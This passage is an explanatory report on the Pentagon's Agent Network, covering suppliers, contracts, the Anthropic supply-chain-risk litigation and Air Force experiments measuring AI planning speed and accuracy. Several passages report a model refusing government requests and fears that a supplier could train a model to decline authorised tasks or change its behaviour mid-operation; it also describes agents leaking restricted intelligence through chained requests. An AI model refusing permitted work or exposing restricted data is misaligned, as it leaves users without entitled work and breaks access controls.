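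The Pentagon's promise of options "within seconds" is hard to reconcile with the number of steps involved. Lumbra says Nebula can handle a job with several of the same steps "in minutes". The agents in the invented case must also do some steps in order, since they can't compare records before retrieving them. They could save time by running searches in parallel and preparing background material before an alert. Agent Network may also be faster than Lumbra's general product, or the "seconds" may cover only the last steps.

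Lumbra advertises "human-in-the-loop controls at every step", but the options could not arrive within seconds if a person had to approve every search and comparison. The controls could still let someone interrupt the agents at any point, though in a fast system people would mostly set the rules beforehand and review the options at the end.

### Why agents need common formats and permissions

Stanley calls Agent Network an "interoperable" network, meaning that its parts can exchange information and use it correctly. Palantir and Lumbra both offer tools for building and running agents. Lumbra says Nebula sits above a customer's existing systems and coordinates work across them. Maven could therefore plausibly supply the data and the map, while Nebula assigns work to agents from either company or from others.

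Nebula connects agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing what a tool does and how an AI model can call it. This means developers don't have to write a new connection for every pair of products. The protocol does not guarantee that two agents will interpret the data they exchange in the same way.

The agents need agreed units, identifiers and definitions as well as a connection. In the invented case, one company's agent might record the photo's time as 01:50 local time while another treats it as 01:50 Greenwich time, and the launcher's calculated speed would then be wrong. Two agents might give the same vehicle different identification numbers, and a third could count it twice. A confidence score of 0.7 is ambiguous if one supplier uses it for the probability that a label is correct and another for the clarity of the image.

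Maven gives suppliers a common base to build on. Breaking Defense reports that people can add other companies' tools to NATO's version while everyone keeps working from the same data. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that a NATO programme had chosen ten prototypes from 425 applications for integration with Maven. This suggests that connecting outside products is practical, although connecting a mapping tool is easier than getting several agents to build on one another's conclusions.

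Permissions are harder to manage when agents pass requests to each other. Suppose an officer without clearance for the radio intercept asks an agent whether the battery is moving. That agent asks a second one, which is allowed to read the intercept and replies, "Yes, it received orders yesterday." The officer has now learned what was in the intercept without opening it. To prevent this, the software has to carry the officer's permissions through the chain of requests, and the answer has to keep the restrictions on the information it came from. StarChart's sensitivity tags could help if every supplier's agents preserved and obeyed them.

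Sharing with allies adds another set of rules. Maven has a tool for handling requests to release information to foreign partners, with a policy library that uses a language model. The US military's own rules also hinder data sharing. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that listed restrictive data rules among the problems in the Pentagon's effort to connect its sensors and commanders. Hegseth's January order to release more data within the department may remove some of those barriers, but it would also increase the number of records that an agent with the wrong permissions could expose.

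## Who supplies the software and AI models, and on what terms?

The Pentagon has named only two suppliers for Agent Network, Palantir and Lumbra, and has not published the terms of either company's work on the project. The agents also need a language model, and it isn't clear which company supplies it. In the launch release, the Department of War describes a combination of "established frontier AI companies" and "new entrants", and "frontier" usually refers to developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Google. But in the same release, Stanley seems to describe the same pairing as "established defense technology leaders" and new entrants, which could mean just Palantir and Lumbra.

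### Lumbra

Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces infantry officer, founded Lumbra in 2025. In November 2026 the company raised $25 million in a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment after its initial "seed" money. Wheatley reports that Point72 Ventures and Ansa Capital led the round and that Costanoa, a seed investor, also took part. The money came from investors, not the Pentagon, and does not show that the agents work well. The Pentagon had named Lumbra in its release less than five months before the round closed, and being named may have attracted investors.

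Wheatley reports that Lumbra won a multimillion-dollar contract with an unnamed US intelligence agency two months after launching its platform, and that its agents were running on a top-secret defence network within six months. The report links to the website of Costanoa, a Lumbra investor, so this account comes at least partly from an interested party. The Pentagon supports part of it, describing Lumbra's technology as operational on government systems, but neither has published results.

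Brown calls the platform "model-neutral". Customers can combine proprietary models with open-weight ones, which they can download and run themselves.

### Palantir's contracts and funding

When Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg moved Maven under the Pentagon AI office in March 2026, he also made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with its own place in the long-term budget. He wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government. Congress can still cut such a programme, but commanders can plan on having the software for years.

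The Army awarded Palantir a five-year Maven contract in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million. The ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual spending can be much lower. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion.

The Pentagon then asked Congress for more than the 2025 contract ceiling in a single year. Its request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes over $2 billion for command-and-control licences and engineering support, according to DefenseScoop's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*. More than $1.5 billion of this would give more people access to Maven. If Congress agrees, the Pentagon will need to raise that ceiling or sign another contract.

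On 4 August 2026, Feinberg issued a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", telling officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to fund them until the end of 2028. He did not identify the products or the budgets that would pay for them (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

Feinberg praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. The money therefore probably relates more to factories than to Agent Network. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department routinely issues similar memos for other companies, but declined to give examples.

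### Does Agent Network have its own budget?

The Pentagon has not announced a budget for Agent Network. In the January strategy, it lists only general funding sources for its AI projects: existing programmes across the armed services, funds from the 2025 law called the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve of withheld budget money.

Press accounts of the fiscal 2027 request do not mention a budget line for Agent Network either. The detailed budget documents could contain one under another name, and part of the budget is classified. Some of the cost may fall under Maven, since staff who use agents through that platform would need licences for it. Without a total, outsiders can't judge whether the time the agents save is worth the cost.

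### Models for classified networks

Agents that scan intelligence need models that can run on classified networks. Until spring 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified network, through Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026).

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers. The first version of the announcement, which Dawn reported from Reuters, listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined soon afterwards. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for systems that hold classified information. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" but includes no prices or contract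 texts.

The eight agreements are with different kinds of companies. OpenAI and Google develop their own models, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. NVIDIA mainly designs chips, while Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly rent out computing power. Even so, the Pentagon now had several sources of models, after recently relying on one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called this "diversity of supply".

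More than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the contract in an open letter that said AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Google signed the next day, SOFX reports, although it had left Project Maven in 2018 after a similar protest.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network eight weeks after announcing the agreements, so the eight companies are the most likely source of Agent Network's models. Neither the Pentagon nor any of the companies has publicly confirmed that it uses any particular model.

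### The "any lawful use" clause

AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. In January, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models free from any such policy that could limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The May agreements contain a similar phrase, but without their texts it is impossible to tell whether all eight companies accepted the same clause.

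Under the clause, the law of war and other laws still bind the Pentagon, but the supplier cannot add prohibitions of its own. Suppose a command uses a model in Agent Network to summarise radio intercepts and later wants it to rank targets. Without the clause, the command would need the supplier's permission if the supplier's policy prohibited ranking targets. With it, the command would only have to satisfy itself that the new use was lawful.

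The clause matters most where the law is vague or older than the technology, because the Pentagon's own lawyers then make the first judgement about what the law allows. The clause also doesn't settle whether the model can do the new job reliably, even if the job is lawful.

A contract also does not change how a model behaves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's model Claude refused some of the agency's requests. The agency was using the standard commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model suitable. The Pentagon could face the same problem with a supplier that signed the clause but trained its model to decline certain military tasks.

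### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of the dispute. The two sides largely agreed on the history it sets out.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company set looser terms for the military than for its commercial customers, letting the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

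That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

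Michael objected that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. In a court declaration, he said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to either limit. If that is true, the requirement would be a practical problem, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to grant an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

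Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its limits. Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

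Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. Michael had written a four-page memo in support, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

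A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. Agent Network launched during that period. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether any early agents used Claude, but any that did would have needed a different model.

### Two labels, two courts

Hegseth used two different laws to label Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained the difference in its brief to the Washington court.

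| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks to national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the label | 8 April: the court left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
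| Further challenge | The government appealed against the March ruling | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

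The technical evidence weakened Michael's warning about an operation in progress. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was on military systems. The government offered no evidence against this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings users cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

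The majority in Washington accepted a different concern, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company could do this without access to military computers by training the next version to refuse certain tasks before delivering it.

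This risk is more plausible than a secret off switch, because developers do train models to refuse requests. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release increases the risk, since each new model may behave differently. But the risk applies to every supplier, and testing can reduce it. The Pentagon and cloud companies already test each new version of Claude before the military uses it, though tests may miss refusals that occur only in unusual situations.

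The judges also differed in how far they would defer to Hegseth. The Washington court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war when it refused to suspend the label in April, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess the decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but concluded that its stated reasons were a pretext.

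The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work, even though Anthropic won in California. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

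### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Voters choose the President and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may fight, and courts can hold them to the law. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, so a supplier that prohibits a lawful use is replacing a public decision with its own.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This could be a serious problem for a network of agents that combined models from several companies, each with its own list of prohibited uses. In the middle of a crisis, staff might find that a supplier's contract barred one agent from completing a step that the others depended on.

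Anthropic's best argument is that a maker may know better than its customer where a product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its understanding of how its models behaved, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. A company may also think a use is wrong even if the product works. Businesses can normally decline a sale for either reason, and a government that disagrees can buy from someone else.

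Hegseth overstated Anthropic's power when he said the limits amounted to a "veto", because the company could neither detect nor stop a prohibited use of a model already on military systems. But officials who intended to honour the contract would still have had to obey the limits.

The two principles are easier to reconcile than the dispute makes them seem. The Pentagon can insist on the clause, Anthropic can refuse to sign, and the Pentagon can choose another supplier. Even Lin, who ruled against the label, wrote that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers. Elected officials' authority over the military does not by itself justify penalising a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also needed to show that Anthropic was a security risk, and the courts have disagreed on whether it did.

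The answer also matters to other suppliers. Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court objects that the ruling broadens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). A supplier that fears the label may be slower to warn the Pentagon that its model is unsuitable for a task, and staff using Agent Network would need that warning.

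Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, would not clearly break Anthropic's rule on lethal autonomous warfare, because commanders decide whether to strike. The disagreement would matter more if the Pentagon later let the agents act on their own. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could make that change without asking the company that supplies the model.

### Could the Pentagon replace Palantir?

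In the January strategy, Hegseth told programme managers to buy AI systems made of replaceable parts so that the Pentagon could change suppliers quickly. They must also obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support", which in Maven's case would mean without Palantir's help.

The Pentagon has made the most progress with models. It has agreements with several developers, and Lumbra says its software can work with any of their models. But changing models can still be slow. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, six times as long as Hegseth allows for bringing in a new model. That order covered all the Pentagon's systems, so replacing a model in one project might be quicker. Staff would still have to check that the new model did each task properly.

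Palantir would be much harder to replace, because staff in every combatant command use Maven. A competitor would have to reconnect the data sources, reproduce the permissions and the links between records, and retrain the staff. Agents could make switching harder still, because people would build them around Maven's data and ways of working. The harder it is to switch, the more power Palantir has to raise prices. It could also favour its own tools for building agents over those of rivals such as Lumbra, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

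A shared platform also has advantages. Running two rival platforms could bring back some of the copying by hand that Maven was meant to end. Palantir has also let other companies connect their products to Maven, which gives the Pentagon a choice of tools. But those companies compete to add to Palantir's platform, and their success makes it more useful and harder for the Pentagon to leave.

The Pentagon promised in May to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave. The agreements it announced the same day widen its choice of models and computing power but do not provide an alternative to Maven. Maven accounts for about three-quarters of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for command-and-control licences and support.

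Hegseth's rule could reduce this dependence if the Pentagon applied it to the platform as well as the models. The Pentagon would need the right to export its data from Maven, along with the definitions, permissions and links that make the data usable. Nothing published about Agent Network shows whether it has that right. The Pentagon could test this by having another company move one command's data to a different platform and run the same agents there without Palantir's help.

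## Does AI make military planning and targeting faster, and are the results as good?

The Pentagon has not published measurements of Agent Network's speed or accuracy. In the US military's published experiments with similar tools, software drafted options far faster than people did, but the quality of those options varied between tools and tasks. Most of the experiments timed only one step of a longer process, so a command would save much less time overall than the headline figures suggest.

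### The DASH experiments

The closest tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which are separate from Agent Network. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025. Each time, software developers had up to two weeks to build tools for one small part of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, used the tools in a simulated fight.

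The task in the April round was to work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable when something appears on the battlefield, such as a launcher to strike or a pilot to rescue. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. US and Canadian battle managers went through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's official account, reports that decisions took about a seventh of the time with the software. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as the people alone, and made errors at about the same rate. But the battle managers did the unaided scenario first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

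In July, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster in total time and 400 times faster per option (0.8 seconds against 320). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also put the gain at about 400 times.

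Some of the July options were unworkable. For example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. The general said two weeks had been too short to build in enough checks. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, since people also make mistakes.

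An equal error rate is less reassuring when the software produces far more options. Henley reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, so at the same error rate they would have produced about 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem.

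The September round covered whole courses of action, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable.

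In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, called MASH, that linked three steps: identifying something on the battlefield, matching forces to it and drafting courses of action. Different companies made the tools for each step, and orchestration software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. This makes MASH the closest of the four experiments to the Pentagon's description of Agent Network.

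Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, or assignment, a week earlier. With the tools, it could complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. This is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. The gain is also much smaller than the July figure, probably because his estimate covers the whole job, including the work people still did, rather than only the software's part.

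| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | No time given | Decisions seven times faster | Error rates about equal |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 16 minutes for three options | About eight seconds for ten options | Officially equal to people, but some options unworkable |
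| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97 percent workable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked steps | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | No figures yet |

### How reliable is the 97 percent figure?

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the September experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data.

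People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons data. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, but the best tools did not. This is an advantage because a staff in a crisis may also have to absorb a lot of unfamiliar material quickly. The 48 percent figure is still a poor guide to how well an experienced joint staff would do.

The best tool's developers had also helped it by putting all the data into a consistent format and translating the written instructions into a form the software could use. Agents searching live intelligence would have to handle late, incomplete and contradictory reports, although Maven does some of the formatting.

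The comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human result. Comparing the average tool with the average team would be fairer, but the Air Force did not give the other tools' scores. It also did not explain who judged whether an option was workable, or whether the judges knew which options came from software.

Ohlund's team saw no "hallucinations", or made-up information, in September. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The result therefore does not show that the software had overcome July's problem with clouds. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

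Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. He also said that drafting courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

### Thunderforge and the 36 percent claim

While DASH was about decisions during a fight, Thunderforge, a separate Pentagon project, gives AI agents to staff who plan campaigns. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, chose Scale AI to lead the project. The Pacific and European commands, both now partners in Agent Network, were to get the software first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The agents are meant to point out weaknesses in draft plans that planners have missed. The Pacific command tried some of them in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's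 *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

An advertisement for Scale AI's ebook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an item in Breaking Defense, makes a narrower claim about the same ebook, that planning teams completed "mission analysis" 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributes the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

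In mission analysis, an early stage of planning, staff work out what their orders require, what they know about the enemy and which forces they have. They then draft courses of action. If mission analysis took a third of planning time, doing it 36 percent faster would shorten the whole process by only 12 percent.

The figure appears to have no published study behind it and has reached the public only through the promotion of Scale AI's ebook. The test may have been good, since control groups are the right way to measure such an effect. But neither the advertisement nor the notice gives the number of planners, their task or how their work was judged. Until the testers publish those details, the 36 percent figure is a vendor's claim about its own product.

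A small trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College is less favourable to the software but easier to assess. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared 14 students doing mission analysis in the usual way with two students using agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform. The 14 students took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), and the pair took two hours (four person-hours).

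The pair's briefing reached "60% equivalence" to the human one. This rose to 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the agents' instructions had gaps. "Equivalence" measures how closely the briefing resembled the students' version, not whether it was correct. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The times aren't fully comparable because the human group's total includes half an hour of rehearsal, while the pair's covers only setting up the agents and generating the products. The trial was a single comparison, and the agents used models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is now old.

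Research on civilian office work suggests that AI's benefits depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI improved completion time on a document task by 34 percent and quality by 17 percent. On a data task, people with AI were no faster, and quality fell by 12 percent. A time saving of about a third is therefore plausible for the reading and writing in mission analysis, but it may not apply to other staff work.

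### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Army reported large gains from Maven well before the war with Iran. Probasco reported that in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could nearly match a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, from the same Georgetown University research centre, uses the corps' results as a benchmark for what AI might do for other military processes. But the results show a saving in staff and don't measure accuracy. They also compare exercises with a war fought two decades earlier, when much of the other technology was different too.

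At the September conference that Harper covered, Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. That is about 340 a day. Maven's users doubled to more than 100,000, largely after the campaign began.

The number of targets struck does not measure the strikes' accuracy or military effect. A strike that hits the wrong building or kills civilians still adds one to the total, and an empty shed counts as much as a loaded missile launcher. To judge military effect, analysts would need to know what the strikes destroyed, how quickly Iran repaired or replaced it, and whether the losses changed what Iran could do.

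It is just as hard to tell how much AI contributed. The pace of strikes also depends on the number of aircraft, crews and weapons, and on the enemy's air defences. Staff may have prepared many of the fixed targets, such as air bases, long before the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign, but this does not show how many of the 13,000 strikes would have happened without it. Comparing the time from detection to decision with and without the software would be useful, for similar targets and equally thorough checks.

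Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. This is evidence that the "find" step in the kill chain has become faster, but he gave no error rate for the markings.

The number of users is an even poorer measure of targeting, because many people use Maven for other work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, had about 33 apps built in Maven in the first two weeks of the war. One of them summarised a day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. The command's data chief gave that figure without saying how often the summaries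 were wrong.

### Why a step 240 times faster may make the whole process only three times faster

Suppose a staff needs 60 minutes to get from a first report to a decision. Gathering data from different systems takes 40 minutes, and checking the evidence, consulting the lawyer and deciding take the other 20. If agents gather the data in ten seconds, that step becomes 240 times faster, but the whole process becomes only about three times faster because the 20 minutes of human work remain.

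Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up for the whole process is:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at two-thirds and *s* at 240, the whole process becomes 2.98 times as fast. The share of time spent on the work being sped up usually matters more than the speed of the software. If gathering data took only 20 of the 60 minutes, the same agents would make the process about 1.5 times as fast. If the Air Force's 13 planning steps all took equally long, drafting courses of action instantly would cut the total time by less than 8 percent. The steps probably take different amounts of time, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

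The human work may not stay at 20 minutes either. If the agents offer ten options instead of three, and each extra one takes three minutes to check, the review grows by 21 minutes. The whole process then takes about 41 minutes, which removes most of the gain. But good links to the evidence could shorten the review, because staff would not have to search for the reports behind each claim.

A busy headquarters also has to handle many cases at once. Suppose one team gathers data and another reviews the cases. If gathering data takes 40 minutes a case, the first team can prepare 36 cases a day. The reviewers can handle 72, so they spend half their time waiting. Agents that take ten seconds a case could prepare 8,640 a day, but the reviewers could still get through only 72. Output would double, and the remaining cases would pile up. Commanders would then have to add reviewers, filter out more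 cases beforehand or spend less time on each one, which would weaken their control.

A fast campaign can still leave time for careful review. At the pace of the Iran strikes, reviewing each target for 20 minutes would take about 113 hours a day, which five teams working around the clock could manage. It is unclear from Stanley's total whether the staff had that much time.

### Does deciding faster win wars?

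The usual argument for speed is that the side in a war that gathers intelligence, decides and sends out orders faster can "lap" the slower one, as Breaking Defense puts it. The slower side then acts on outdated information.

This argument is strongest for targets and threats that soon disappear. If a missile launcher will reach a tunnel in half an hour, a staff that needs 60 minutes will miss it, but even a modest threefold speedup, to 20 minutes, leaves time to act. Speed matters much less for a fixed target such as a bridge.

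Faster drafting can also leave more time for thought, since a commander who receives options after one minute instead of 19 could spend the other 18 checking them. In longer planning cycles, faster drafting could let planners react to events sooner. The US military plans each day's air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and CSET argues that AI offers a chance to revisit that decades-old timetable.

Much of the case that AI speeds up military planning comes from organisations with an interest in promoting it. Scale AI, which sells planning agents, argues that the agents could run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* concludes that smaller staffs produce better options more quickly than large traditional ones. The Pentagon AI office, which runs Agent Network, funded that report. Its argument may still be right, but independent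 tests would be better evidence.

Sceptics can argue that faster software only moves the delay elsewhere, perhaps to intelligence analysis. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said in November 2026 that AI had proved its worth in recognising targets, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", according to *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026). He accepted that AI speeds up research and searches, so he probably meant that it cannot replace an analyst's judgement. He said this more than four months after the Pentagon announced agents that would turn intelligence into options. If he is right, the agents may find possible launchers quickly, but people will still need time to work out what the enemy is doing.

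Munitions are another limit. Even if every target took only one weapon, 90 days at the pace of the Iran campaign would use more than 30,000. After citing the 13,000 strikes, Stanley asked whether US supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years. At the conference Harper covered, he said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data all the way back to manufacturers. Defense One reports that the war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around the munitions it would have over 90 days.

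The Pentagon can use AI on these delays as well. CSET suggests that AI would be useful for resupplying Army units with ammunition, and Transportation Command staff already use apps to track cargo. With better data, commanders could learn of a shortage weeks earlier or send scarce missiles to the units that need them most. But better data could not increase the supply of missiles in time for next week's strikes, and in a long war, a command that picks targets faster than factories can replace its weapons would run out of them sooner.

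## How could the agents go wrong?

The Pentagon has not described any mistakes by Agent Network's agents, so outsiders have to infer the likely failures from arithmetic, tests of language models and accidents involving other systems.

### Errors that build up over several steps

An agent that is usually right at each step can still make frequent mistakes on jobs with many steps. Suppose a job has five steps: retrieving the records, matching them to the right vehicle, comparing the times, calculating distances and drafting the options. If the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. With 20 steps, it falls to about 36 percent.

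Checks between the steps help a great deal. Suppose a program checks each result, catches 80 percent of the mistakes and sends those steps back for one more try. Each step then succeeds 98.8 percent of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and all five succeed 94 percent of the time. With only a single, equally reliable check at the end, all five would succeed 91 percent of the time, and the agents would have to redo the whole job whenever the check found a mistake.

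Real checks may catch fewer mistakes. A second copy of the same language model, given the same records, may misread them in the same way. If it caught only 20 percent of mistakes, all five steps would succeed 81 percent of the time, little better than with no checks. Recomputing a distance with a calculator, or having an analyst open the original photo, is more likely to reveal the model's mistakes.

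Mistakes at different steps can also affect each other. A later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, but it can also hide one. If one agent drops the word "possible" when it summarizes a report, the agents that use the summary can't tell that the report was uncertain.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Agents that scan continuously will examine many objects, few of which will be targets. Suppose a computer-vision model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It finds 45 launchers and misses five, but it also flags about 100 of the other 9,950 vehicles. Staff receive about 145 alerts, and more than two-thirds of them are wrong.

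The share of alerts that are false differs from the model's 1 percent false alarm rate because it also depends on how rare the targets are. A few changes to the example show the effect.

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
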